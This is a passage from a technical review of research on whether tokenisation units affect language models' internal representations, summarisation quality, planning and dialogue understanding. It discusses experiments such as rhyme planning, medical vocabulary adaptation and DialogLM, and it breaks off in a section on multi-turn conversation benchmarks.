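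Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the hidden state of the full stop in one sentence, such as "Dave is nice.", with that from another, such as "Ben is purple.", and asked whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the swapped-in sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at most other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Some models therefore gather information about a sentence at its full stop, but not all models do.

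### From one paragraph to the next

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the token that marks a paragraph break. They had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write long answers and saved its hidden states at each break. In one method, they copied these states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they used a linear map to turn the states into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program can turn back into text. The table gives a program's scores for how similar in meaning the results were to the paragraph the model actually wrote.

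| Source of the text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Hidden states turned into a sentence embedding | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text, written again | 0.82 |

The states at the break were thus about as useful as seeing five tokens of the paragraph. The subject was easier to recover from them than the content. With the embedding method, 76% of the texts were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared details and some supporting facts with the original. That 3% rose to 15% with copied states, and to 79% when the paragraph was written again from the full text. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to read the outline of a whole answer from the states at its start, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

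These figures may understate the information available to a model. Attention lets it use every earlier token as it writes, so it doesn't have to pack a paragraph into one position. A low score for a single hidden state therefore shows only that the state doesn't hold the whole idea, not that the model lacks it.

Attention may respond to paragraph breaks. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) uses a matched random control to test whether a break changes how a model relates the tokens on either side, beyond what their distance apart would predict. The depth of the effect depended on the collection of texts, so it is hard to say how much is due to the model. Even a clear effect would show that the model treats the break as a boundary, but not that it has represented what the paragraph is about.

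### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To write a good summary, a model should have some idea of the main point before it picks the words. Rhyming is a simpler case of this kind of planning, because the sound and position of the last word are known in advance.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Asked to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote lines that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected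 word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, steering at any other position did not have this effect.

They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that the cases they published are ones where it worked.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and of lines that rhyme with "sick", then added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the unaltered model's second line ended with the original one. The words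 before the rhyme changed too. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A similar change at the end of a question made models switch between "a" and "an" before they had written the noun.

Maar and colleagues call such planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. That claim may be too strong, since in most of the models the change worked well only at the last word of the first line. There it may simply alter the model's representation of that word's sound, which the model can look up again when it needs a rhyme. The change had a strong effect at the line break, after the rhyming word, only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The altered words in the middle of the second line are stronger evidence of planning, because they would not be expected to change if the model looked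 for a rhyme only at the end.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes a particular later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. In Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan grew with size. Models that planned had features for a word such as "accountant" that made them write "an" instead of "a". When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

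*Where's the Plan?* (2026) most directly separates the information that can be read from a model from the information the model uses. In all three model families it covers, probes could detect information suited to planning at the line break once the models were large enough. But interventions found places that steered the later text in only some sizes and designs of model, and strong probe results did not predict where. Probes alone would therefore have overstated how many models plan.

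These experiments show that models plan for one word, usually over a single line. They do not show that a model settles the argument of a report before it starts to write. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters. Planning increased with model size, so the much larger models of late 2026 probably do more of it.

### What the rebuilding costs

Even if models can rebuild words, sentences and ideas from tokens, one could argue that the mismatch matters because better tokens would save them this work. Rebuilding takes up layers and sometimes fails, and splitting words into several tokens makes sequences longer.

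Kaplan and colleagues could usually recover a word from its last token after three to five layers, though some words took up to 15 of the model's 32 layers. This doesn't show how much of the model's capacity goes to combining tokens into words, because the early layers also process words that have a single token. A fair measurement would compare models that differ only in whether they have to combine tokens into words, and show how the model without that task uses the spare capacity.

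The extra length that comes from splitting words is easier to measure. Kaplan and colleagues added vocabulary entries to Llama 2 for split words that it could already rebuild, starting each entry from the hidden state in which the model had combined the word's tokens. They trained the new entries briefly and left the rest of the model unchanged. Texts then needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens. Attention computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so this would reduce it by about 20% to 27%.

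Accuracy at predicting the next token fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9% on English Wikipedia, from 51.7% to 51.1% on medical abstracts and from 53.5% to 53.2% on Arabic Wikipedia. The comparison slightly disadvantages the new entries, since a whole word is harder to predict than its first piece. Still, if having to combine pieces into words had been limiting the model, removing that step might have raised accuracy, and it did not.

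The best measure of errors is the fall in accuracy from 95% to 88% at naming capitals when the country's name was in two pieces. This probably overstates the harm in ordinary text, where the tokeniser splits a given name in much the same way each time and the model has seen those pieces together in training. Models could do worse with a rare drug name in a medical report than with a country's name, but the test did not include such words. Kaplan and colleagues found that 22.6% of split words could not be recovered from any hidden state, but this is not an error rate because they did not check whether the model misunderstood those words. The errors measured for glitch tokens don't count here because they don't come from joining pieces.

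All of these measurements concern words. None of the experiments measured how much processing a model needs to assemble a sentence or an idea from tokens, or how often it fails. The weak results for outlines are not clear evidence of such a failure, because Pochinkov and colleagues tested one small model and could not rule out that it held the outline in a form their linear map missed.

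## Does the choice of units affect summarisation?

If a model summarises a sixty-page report and leaves out the main finding, the tokeniser is only one possible cause. The model may have seen few reports of that length in training, the last pages may have exceeded its input limit, or unlucky opening words may have steered the summary towards a side issue. A model whose tokens were whole clauses could fail in all these ways too, so a bad summary alone doesn't show that the choice of units caused the failure.

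A fair test would change only the units, but this is hard to do exactly. A larger vocabulary also makes the model larger, while longer tokens reduce computation and let a model with a fixed input limit read more of a long document.

That extra text can be mistaken for an effect of the units. Chirkova and Troshin (2023), in *CODEBPE*, trained models to write short descriptions of program code and cut off each program after 250 tokens. One tokeniser gave every punctuation mark its own token. Another could join runs such as "]):" into one token, which reduced the number of tokens by 17% on average, and the model that used it wrote better descriptions. When Chirkova and Troshin cut off the programs in a fairer way, the two models did equally well.

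### The same model with different vocabularies

Unigram's lead over BPE in Telugu came from models that did not write summaries, but an older test compared the two methods on English summaries. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a summarisation model with an encoder that reads the document and a decoder that writes the summary. To choose its vocabulary, they trained smaller versions with about 223 million parameters on the same web pages for the same number of steps, changing only the tokeniser.

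Each version then had further training on four kinds of summary: one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (the XSum dataset), bullet points from CNN and the Daily Mail, summaries of WikiHow instructions, and Reddit users' short versions of their own stories. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words between a generated summary and a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

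| Vocabulary | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, 32,000 | 39.23 | 41.86 | 35.22 | 24.04 |
| Unigram, 32,000 | 38.94 | 41.75 | 36.94 | 24.17 |
| Unigram, 64,000 | 39.17 | 41.89 | 37.58 | 24.47 |
| Unigram, 96,000 | 39.33 | 42.22 | 37.38 | 24.10 |
| Unigram, 128,000 | 39.26 | 41.76 | 37.66 | 23.74 |
| Unigram, 256,000 | 38.55 | 41.98 | 36.94 | 23.63 |

At 32,000 entries, BPE and Unigram scored within 0.3 points of each other on three datasets, and Unigram led by 1.7 points on WikiHow. Larger vocabularies contain longer tokens, up to whole words, so scores should have risen with vocabulary size if short tokens had been making the summaries worse. Scores rose a little and then fell, and the model with 256,000 entries scored lower than the one with 96,000 on all four datasets. The best and worst Unigram vocabularies differed by less than one point on each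 dataset, whereas training for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 2.1 points on XSum, and training on web pages rather than skipping that step added 9.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Each entry takes 768 numbers in these models, so going from 32,000 to 256,000 entries adds about 172 million parameters. The models also read at most 512 tokens, while the CNN and Daily Mail articles average about 700 words, so how much of an article each model read depended partly on its vocabulary. Both differences favour the large vocabularies, which makes it more informative that they did not do better. Rare entries may have offset the advantage, because each appears less often in training.

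In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with larger models. They took the tokenisers of six published models, with vocabularies from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, and trained two new models with each, one of roughly 350 million parameters and one of roughly 2.7 billion. All twelve were trained on the same mostly English web text and then trained to write XSum summaries. The summaries were scored with a model trained to judge similarity, which compares each summary with the reference one sentence at a time.

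The small models scored between 36.0 and 37.4. Five of the six large models scored between 42.1 and 43.0, so increasing the model's size raised the score by about five points, while the choice among these five tokenisers changed it by less than one. The sixth, which used the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4, scored only 39.0. Lotz and colleagues trained each model once, so they cannot tell whether this gap comes from the tokeniser or from chance. The small model with the same tokeniser scored 36.5 and beat one of the other small models, which suggests that the tokeniser is not clearly worse for summaries.

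More generally, the tokenisers' ranking at the small size did not predict their ranking at the large size. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The number of tokens a tokeniser cut the text into was also unrelated to the summary score.

The same twelve models also translated between English and four other languages, and the tokeniser had a large effect. The small model with the best tokeniser, which covers 23 languages, translated better than the large model with GPT-2's tokeniser, which was designed for English. The experiment could therefore detect a large effect of units, but it found little effect on English summaries. An XSum summary is a single sentence about a news article, so the result leaves open whether units matter when summarising an argument that runs over many pages.

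None of these tokenisers has tokens longer than a word. Chirkova and Troshin tested longer tokens on program code, where a phrase such as "for i in range" can be a single token. In their most permissive tokeniser, almost half the vocabulary consisted of such combinations, and programs took 40% fewer tokens. The model's descriptions of the code were as good as before or marginally worse, even though it could read more of each program before the cut-off. The same tokeniser made models better at recognising that two functions do the same job and worse at writing code. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so these results may not carry over to reports and articles.

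### Adding medical words

Small tokens should do the most harm in specialised text, because general tokenisers have few entries for its terms. Llama's tokeniser, for example, cuts "Osteoporosis" into "O", "ste", "opor" and "osis", and a model has to get all four right to write the word.

Researchers measure such splitting with the fragment score, the average number of tokens per word:

fragment score = number of tokens ÷ number of words

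Suppose a summary reads "Osteoporosis raises fracture risk", and the tokeniser splits "Osteoporosis" into four tokens but keeps each of the other words whole. The summary has seven tokens for four words, so its score is 7/4, or 1.75. If the vocabulary had an entry for "Osteoporosis", the score would be 1.

In *MEDVOC*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2024) added medical words and word pieces to three older summarisation models, BertSumAbs, BART and PEGASUS, and tested them on four small datasets. The task in EBM and BioASQ is to answer a medical question from research abstracts, while in MeQSum and CHQSum it is to shorten a patient's long question.

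1. They collect words from the human summaries that the model's tokeniser splits into more than three pieces, along with any other split words that a medical dictionary program recognises.
2. They build candidate pieces from these words and keep those that are common in abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. They also add other frequent pieces from the abstracts.
3. They try 240 ways of setting the number of added pieces, calculate the fragment score for each, and pick the smallest vocabulary whose score is within 0.04 of the best.
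4. They train the model to write titles for 312,000 PubMed abstracts, so that it learns the new entries, and then train it on the dataset itself.

Training a model for each of the 240 settings would have taken 450 days on their hardware, while the search using the fragment score takes about two. The score assumes that less splitting leads to better summaries.

MEDVOC scored higher than its baseline on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The gain was 15.74% when the models had no training on the dataset itself, 4.80% with a few examples and 5.99% with all of them. However, the comparison mixes the effect of the new units with that of training on medical text, because the baseline models had the old vocabulary and also spent their extra training stage on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail instead of medical abstracts.

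Balde and colleagues also trained a proper control, which had the medical training and the old vocabulary. These are the ROUGE-L scores with all the training examples, averaged over the three models:

| Dataset | News training, old vocabulary | Medical training, old vocabulary | Medical training, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 18.65 | 19.35 | 20.03 |
| BioASQ | 42.31 | 43.60 | 45.98 |
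| MeQSum | 50.51 | 52.47 | 53.63 |
| CHQSum | 38.36 | 38.45 | 38.75 |

Across the four datasets, the average rises by 2.1 points from the first column to the last. The medical training accounts for 1.0 of these points and the new vocabulary for 1.1. The new vocabulary beat the control in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it helped most on BioASQ, where the summaries have the highest share of split words.

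Some of the remaining differences are probably due to chance. On MeQSum, PEGASUS gained only 30 entries in a vocabulary of more than 96,000, yet it scored 1.9 points below the control. Such a small change is unlikely to have caused that difference, and the test has only 150 questions. BertSumAbs gained 167 entries on the same dataset and scored 5.2 points above its control, which accounts for most of the average gain there.

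On the 10% of EBM and BioASQ examples whose summaries had the most split words, the new vocabulary beat the news-trained baseline by 17.29%. Balde and colleagues report that the control with the old vocabulary beat the same baseline by 29% on such examples. If they calculated both averages in the same way, the new vocabulary did worse than the control where it should have helped most.

People with medical training judged 88% of MEDVOC's summaries to be faithful to the source, against 59% for the baseline. They compared MEDVOC only with models trained on news, so the gap may reflect the benefit of training on medical text, and it doesn't show how much the vocabulary contributed.

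### When a tokeniser ignores its new words

Adding a word to a BPE vocabulary does not guarantee that the tokeniser will use it, as Balde, Roy and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adaptive BPE Tokenization for Enhanced Vocabulary Adaptation in Finetuning Pretrained Language Models*. The merges for new words go at the end of BPE's ordered list, so the tokeniser applies the older merges first. For example, if "cholesterol" is added to the vocabulary, an older merge may still join its final "l" to the "e" that follows it in "hypercholesterolemia", and the tokeniser can then no longer form the new token. In BART and a similar model, 64% of the added entries were still split into smaller pieces.

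Their remedy, AdaptBPE, looks first for the longest added entry inside each word and protects it from being cut. Ordinary merging then handles the remaining letters. This makes for a better test of units than MEDVOC's main comparison, because the model and the added entries stay the same and only the cuts change. Balde and colleagues ran it with BART:

| Dataset | Fragment score, ordinary BPE | Fragment score, AdaptBPE | ROUGE-L, ordinary BPE | ROUGE-L, AdaptBPE |
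|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 3.00 | 2.31 | 20.65 | 20.73 |
| BioASQ | 3.14 | 2.71 | 48.02 | 47.72 |
| MeQSum | 3.34 | 3.15 | 55.88 | 58.00 |
| CHQSum | 2.94 | 2.67 | 40.59 | 41.92 |

The average gain in ROUGE-L is just under 2%, but larger reductions in splitting didn't consistently bring larger gains. EBM had the largest drop in fragment score and almost no gain in ROUGE-L, while MeQSum had the smallest drop and the largest gain. If less splitting simply led to better summaries, EBM should have gained the most and MeQSum the least.

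Two results are stronger. AdaptBPE improved ROUGE-L by about 10% on the tenth of examples whose summaries had the most split words, with gains on all four datasets. Medical raters also judged 39 of 40 summaries faithful with AdaptBPE, compared with 31 of 40 without it. Both samples are small, as a tenth of the MeQSum test set is 15 questions. But the comparison changes little besides where words are split, so it is the best evidence from the older models that splitting medical words can harm summaries.

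### Larger models and larger vocabularies

The models in those experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and have at most 568 million parameters. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization* that Llama 3.1 still cuts medical words into too many pieces, even with its larger vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Language models also did much worse on examples with many such words. That drop alone doesn't show that the splitting is the cause, because a text full of rare terms would be hard for a model with any tokeniser. But adding medical vocabulary helped in their tests, and medical experts found the resulting summaries more relevant and faithful.

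Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with a stricter control in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*. They adapted Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) by giving each model 10,000 new vocabulary entries from medical or Indian legal text, then training it further on text from the same field. Some of the new entries replaced glitch tokens or entries that the tokeniser could never produce. The control models were trained on the same text with the same settings but kept their old vocabulary.

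The models summarised clinical case reports and court judgments, with one example summary in the prompt. Besides a random test set, there were two harder ones, made of the examples with the most split words in the document or in the human summary. The table shows how much the new vocabulary changed the control's ROUGE score for shared word order, in points:

| Model and field | Random examples | Many split words in the document | Many split words in the summary |
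|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | +0.09 | +0.39 | −0.27 |
| Qwen, medical | +0.31 | +0.15 | +0.71 |
| Llama, legal | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| Qwen, legal | −1.45 | −1.56 | −1.50 |

Most of the changes are too small to matter, and the largest are losses. There was little to repair in legal text, since Llama's tokeniser already used only 1.03 to 1.08 tokens per word. On medical summaries with many split words, the fragment score fell from 1.34 to 1.12 for Llama and from 1.36 to 1.14 for Qwen. The ROUGE score fell for one model and rose for the other.

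Balde and colleagues suggest that ROUGE misses part of the benefit, because the adapted models use more words that don't appear in the source, and these may express the right meaning differently. They asked other language models to rate 100 medical and 20 legal summaries from 1 to 5. The medical ratings rose on every criterion, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. For Llama, coherence rose from 2.70 to 3.30 and faithfulness from 3.48 to 3.84. The legal ratings were mixed, with faithfulness rising for both models but coherence falling for Qwen.

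These ratings suggest that whole medical words make summaries somewhat better in ways that word overlap doesn't capture. The evidence is weak because it comes from one judge model per field and few summaries. The explanation fails for Qwen's legal summaries, because their BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, also fell by more than a point.

The clearest benefit was faster training. On medical text, the adapted models reached their best version after 3,500 training steps, while the controls needed 7,500 to 8,000. On legal text, the adapted models needed 6,500 steps and the controls 10,000 to 10,500.

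Balde and colleagues also found that their adapted models scored higher than GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and took this as a sign that large models need new vocabulary too. The scores don't support this, because the control Llama with its old vocabulary did almost as well as the best adapted model. On random medical examples, the control had a ROUGE score of 24.89, the best adapted model 24.98 and GPT-5-mini 21.80. GPT-5-mini lacked the example in the prompt and the further training in the field that the control had.

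### Sentences and clauses as units

A model can also keep its tokens and work with larger units in its training task. To train PEGASUS, Zhang and colleagues removed whole sentences from each document and had the model write them from the remaining text. They scored each sentence by its word overlap with the rest of the document and removed the top 30%, because such sentences can serve as a rough substitute for a summary.

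They compared this with the older method of hiding 15% of the tokens at random. Removing random sentences beat hiding tokens by 2.1 to 4.1 ROUGE-1 points on the four datasets. Choosing important sentences instead of random ones added at most another 0.5 points. These effects are larger than those of most vocabulary changes, and the sentence seems to be the better unit.

But the two tasks differ in more than the size of the gap. Hiding tokens trains only the encoder, so that version of the model started learning to summarise with a decoder that had not been trained to write and had to share the encoder's parameters. The version that wrote missing sentences had already trained its decoder for 500,000 steps. A fairer comparison is with BART, whose training included writing text to fill shorter random gaps. The full-size PEGASUS, trained on web pages, scored 45.20 on XSum against BART's 45.14,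 and 43.90 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles against BART's 44.16. These scores give no sign that whole sentences were better than shorter stretches, though the comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in size and training text. In any case, PEGASUS writes the missing sentences one token at a time, unlike models that predict a whole sentence or several tokens in one step.

Another line of work changes the units that a system copies. Extractive summarisers don't write new text. They select passages from the document, usually whole sentences, and a sentence often contains more than the summary needs. Take this one, which has three EDUs:

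"The clinic will close in March, | although staff had asked for more time, | because the roof is unsafe."

Suppose the human summary is "The clinic will close in March." A system that selects sentences has to copy the whole 18-word sentence. This includes all six words of the human summary, so recall is 1, but only six of the 18 words match, so precision is a third. The ROUGE-1 score, which combines the two, is 0.5. A system that selects EDUs can copy the first clause alone and score 1, leaving room for another point from the document.

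DiscoBERT, a system from 2020, works this way. Some clauses don't make sense alone, such as "although staff had asked for more time", so DiscoBERT automatically analyses the discourse relations in the document to keep dependent clauses with the ones they rely on.

In this example the sentence is too large a unit, whereas the mismatch claim is that tokens are too small. DiscoBERT also doesn't test that claim directly, because it is built on BERT and reads subword tokens, as the systems that select sentences do. The EDUs determine only what it may copy. The problem DiscoBERT solves hardly arises for today's language models, which write their own summaries and can drop the clause about the staff without any rule about units.

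### The units inside the measure

Most of the evidence on summaries depends on ROUGE, which is itself affected by how text is divided into units. A program splits the summary and the reference into words and counts the words they share. Splitting text into words is easy in English but difficult in a language such as Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) report in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* that a common ROUGE package can give scores near zero for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser. They used the subword tokeniser of mT5, a multilingual model from Google.

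Scoring with subwords instead of words changes what counts as a match. If the reference reads "Osteoporosis worsened" and the summary reads "Osteoarthritis worsened", the summary names the wrong disease. One of the two words matches, so ROUGE-1 is 0.5. If a tokeniser splits the disease names into "O", "ste", "opor", "osis" and "O", "ste", "o", "arthritis", and leaves "worsened" whole, three of five tokens match and the score rises to 0.6. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent units, changes even more, because a correct word split into four pieces has three matching pairs within it.

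An experiment on units therefore needs to score every summary with the same tokeniser. If it scored each model with that model's own tokeniser, a new vocabulary with whole entries for both diseases would lower the score for the same wrong summary from 0.6 back to 0.5.

Even a consistent ROUGE score is only a partial guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5, and PEGASUS's summaries averaged 3.6 against 3.1 for the human-written references that ROUGE treats as the ideal. Palen-Michel and Lignos found that the best models differed somewhat depending on the measure, and that language models may evaluate summaries less reliably in languages with little training data. It is therefore hard to tell whether a change of one ROUGE point, which is larger than most of the vocabulary effects in English, makes a summary better or worse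 for a reader.

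## Does the choice of units affect dialogue understanding?

To follow a conversation, a reader keeps track of who said what, what each utterance does, and which earlier utterance it responds to. "Yes" is a promise in reply to "Can you pick her up?" but only states a fact in reply to "Is her train late?" The token could be the same in both replies, so the reader needs the preceding question to tell them apart.

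Researchers test part of this skill with dialogue act recognition, in which a program labels each utterance by what it does, such as "question", "greeting" or "agreement". Elmadany and colleagues labelled their Egyptian customer-service calls by hand. Near the end of one call, the operator asks whether the customer needs any other service, and the customer answers "merci". On its own, the word means "thank you", but its label is "Disagree" because in reply to that question it means "no, thanks". A program needs the operator's question to choose this label, and no way of splitting "merci" into tokens would supply it.

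### Characters against words

The most direct test of units in dialogue predates today's chat models. *A Study on Dialog Act Recognition using Character-Level Tokenization* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2018) compared characters with words as the input to a program that labels dialog acts. It used two collections of transcripts. Switchboard has 1,155 English telephone conversations on many topics, with 42 labels. DIHANA has 900 Spanish calls to a train information service, in which a person played the part of the machine, and the study used 11 labels for it.

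The word and character models used the same kind of network. It turns each unit into a list of numbers, examines every run of neighbouring units of a few fixed lengths, and uses the strongest signals to pick a label. The runs were one, two and three units long for words, while lengths of three, five and seven worked best for characters. For example, the three-character runs in "Can you pick her up?" include "up?", which is good evidence of a question or a request.

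The table shows the percentage of utterances labelled correctly, averaged over ten training runs. "Context" means that the network also received the correct labels of the three preceding utterances and an indicator of whether the speaker had changed.

| Input | Switchboard | DIHANA |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 72.2 | 92.0 |
| Words, with number lists learned from other text | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| Single characters | 60.8 | 85.7 |
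| Characters in runs of 3, 5 and 7 | 72.1 | 92.4 |
| The same, with punctuation | 73.2 | 93.7 |
| The same, with punctuation and capitals | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| Characters and words together | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Words and context | 78.4 | 98.3 |
| Characters, words and context | 79.0 | 99.1 |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that characters work better than words and that combining the two works best. The combination did best in both collections, but characters clearly beat words only on the Spanish calls. On Switchboard, characters tied with the better word model when punctuation was included and were a point behind it without punctuation.

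Part of the lead on DIHANA is an artefact of transcription. The transcribers capitalised words inside the callers' utterances, such as city names, but not inside the system's. Capitals therefore indicated who was speaking, which narrowed the choice of label because callers and the system share only five of the 11 labels.

Characters can help because some clues to an utterance's function are smaller than a word. A prefix can make a word negative, an ending can mark an adverb, and a question mark is a single character. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the role of prefixes and endings by reducing every word to its dictionary form, which removes many endings. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on Switchboard and hardly at all on DIHANA. Punctuation contributed more, 1.1 and 1.3 points respectively, but current tokenisers already keep punctuation marks, mostly as separate tokens.

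These results count against the idea that larger units are always better, but single characters did worst by a wide margin. The network needed groups of characters about as long as an affix or a short word. It built larger units from small input, like the language models that fuse the pieces of a split word.

Context mattered far more than the choice between characters and words. It raised the better word model's score by 5.2 points on Switchboard, nearly six times the gain from adding characters. A working system would have to predict the earlier labels itself and would make mistakes, so it would gain less from context. The study predates the use of large language models for such tasks and did not include subword tokens.

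Both collections were already divided into utterances, but in other cases a program may have to divide the text first. Elmadany and colleagues trained a program that predicts whether each word starts a new utterance. It uses the neighbouring words and their parts of speech, ignores punctuation, and achieved an F1 of 90.7%. The Arabic word for "and" shows why the neighbouring words matter. It joins two nouns in a question about the difference between current and savings accounts, but starts a second utterance when a caller wants to open an account "and" asks what the steps are.

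### How a model knows who is speaking

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. A program first inserts special tokens that mark the turns, along with the role of each speaker, such as user or assistant. In Meta's Llama 3 format, one special token closes each turn and two others enclose the role of the next speaker. The tokeniser keeps each marker whole and never merges it with the text around it. The model therefore already has a token at the boundary of one larger unit, the turn.

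These markers cover only the parties to the chat. If a user pastes in the transcript of a five-person meeting, the whole transcript is inside one user turn, and ordinary text such as "Priya:" shows who is speaking.

Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, studied how much weight models give to speaker labels. They used GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT, a model designed for dialogue, and two collections of spoken English, Switchboard and Map Task. In Map Task, one person describes a route that the other draws on a map. Each sample had ten turns, each beginning with "A:" or "B:".

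For each sample, they estimated how much every earlier token contributed to the model's prediction of the tenth turn, and added up the contributions within each turn and each label. They then divided each sum by the largest absolute value among the sums and subtracted the average of the results. For example, sums of 4, 2 and 0 would become 1, 0.5 and 0 after the division, and 0.5, 0 and −0.5 after the subtraction. A positive result means that part of the conversation helped the prediction more than the average part did.

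Molnar and colleagues then trained the models further on the conversations. Afterwards, the weight on speaker labels was more even across the ten turns, most of all in DialoGPT. The weight on the words did not become more even, and on Switchboard the models came to rely more on recent turns, especially those of the other speaker. Molnar and colleagues speculate that the models had learned to use the labels as markers of structure.

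This fits with models treating a label as the edge of a turn, but it is weak evidence that they track who said what, because Molnar and colleagues did not remove or swap the labels to see whether the models then confused the speakers.

### Training on turns and linking utterances

Models can also learn about turns from their training task, as PEGASUS did with whole sentences. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *DialogLM* that a single turn is a poor unit for this, because many turns are greetings or small talk. Instead, they damaged a window of several consecutive turns, up to a tenth of the conversation, and trained the model to restore it from the damaged version and the rest of the conversation.

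| Kind of damage | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Speaker mask | Hides half of the speakers' names |
| Turn splitting | Cuts the turn with the most sentences into several and hides the names on the new ones |
| Turn merging | Joins neighbouring turns under the first speaker's name |
| Text infilling | Replaces short runs of words with blanks |
| Turn permutation | Shuffles the turns |

Splitting the turn could separate the friend's "Can you pick her up?" from the sentence before it and remove the name. To correct for this, the model would have to work out that the same person said both sentences.

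Zhong and colleagues started from an existing model, UniLM, and trained it on transcripts of 463,596 media interviews and 138,086 films and television programmes. Their control had the same transcripts but kept UniLM's original training task, which separates the effect of the task from that of seeing more dialogue. They tested the models on meetings about product design (AMI), academic meetings (ICSI), questions about meetings (QMSum) and recaps of television episodes (ForeverDreaming and TVMegaSite). These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

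| Dataset | UniLM | Dialogue data, old task | Dialogue data, turn windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 51.92 | 52.67 | 54.49 |
| ICSI | 46.75 | 48.43 | 49.25 |
| QMSum | 29.14 | 29.19 | 34.02 |
| ForeverDreaming | 32.16 | 33.29 | 35.42 |
| TVMegaSite | 43.42 | 44.07 | 45.04 |

More dialogue raised the score by 0.9 points on average, and the new task added another 2.1, though nearly half of that second gain came from QMSum. The new task also helped the model find where a meeting changes topic.

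The two tasks differ in more than their use of turns, so Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of removing different kinds of damage from the training of a version that could read longer texts. Removing turn splitting and merging lowered scores by 0.9 points on QMSum and 1.4 on TVMegaSite. Removing text infilling, which ignores turns, lowered them by 0.4 and 0.8. Training on damaged turns therefore seems to have helped the model more than training on text with blanks, although splitting and merging are two kinds of damage and were removed together. All of these gains came without changing the model's vocabulary.

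Another approach gives the model the links between utterances. In 2020, Feng and colleagues built DDAMS, a system that summarises meetings using a graph. Each utterance is a point in the graph, and each line between two points is labelled with a discourse relation, such as question and answer. The graph connects a question directly to its answer, even if the answer comes ten turns later.

In the results listed by Zhong and colleagues, DDAMS had the best score on AMI for shared word pairs (ROUGE-2), at 22.32 against 20.03 for DialogLM and 18.83 for BART. On ICSI, however, its ROUGE-1 score was 40.41, well below BART's 46.23 and DialogLM's 49.25. AMI contains only 137 meetings and ICSI only 59, and the systems differ in much besides the graph, so these scores don't show how much the links contributed. Like the system that selects EDUs for summaries, DDAMS uses larger units alongside ordinary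 tokens rather than replacing them.

### Requests spread over several turns

Recent criticism of language models in dialogue is based mostly on failures in long conversations. Wyatt and colleagues cite a 2024 test of long-term conversation memory by Maharana and colleagues, in which models had trouble with long contexts and with the timing of events even when they could accept long inputs.

*Hy-MultiTurn*, a test from July 2026, measures several skills of this kind separately. It reports scores from 19.6% to 90.0% in the category that includes keeping up with facts that change during a conversation. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a value that the user had already replaced, because its own earlier replies still contained it. Grok 4.5 had the information that a user owned a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, but it recommended other flowers that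 are also poisonous to them. This failure to apply a fact consistently is hard to blame on token size.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, solving school maths problems and summarising about twenty documents. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long he will take to get ready, then adds one fact per turn.

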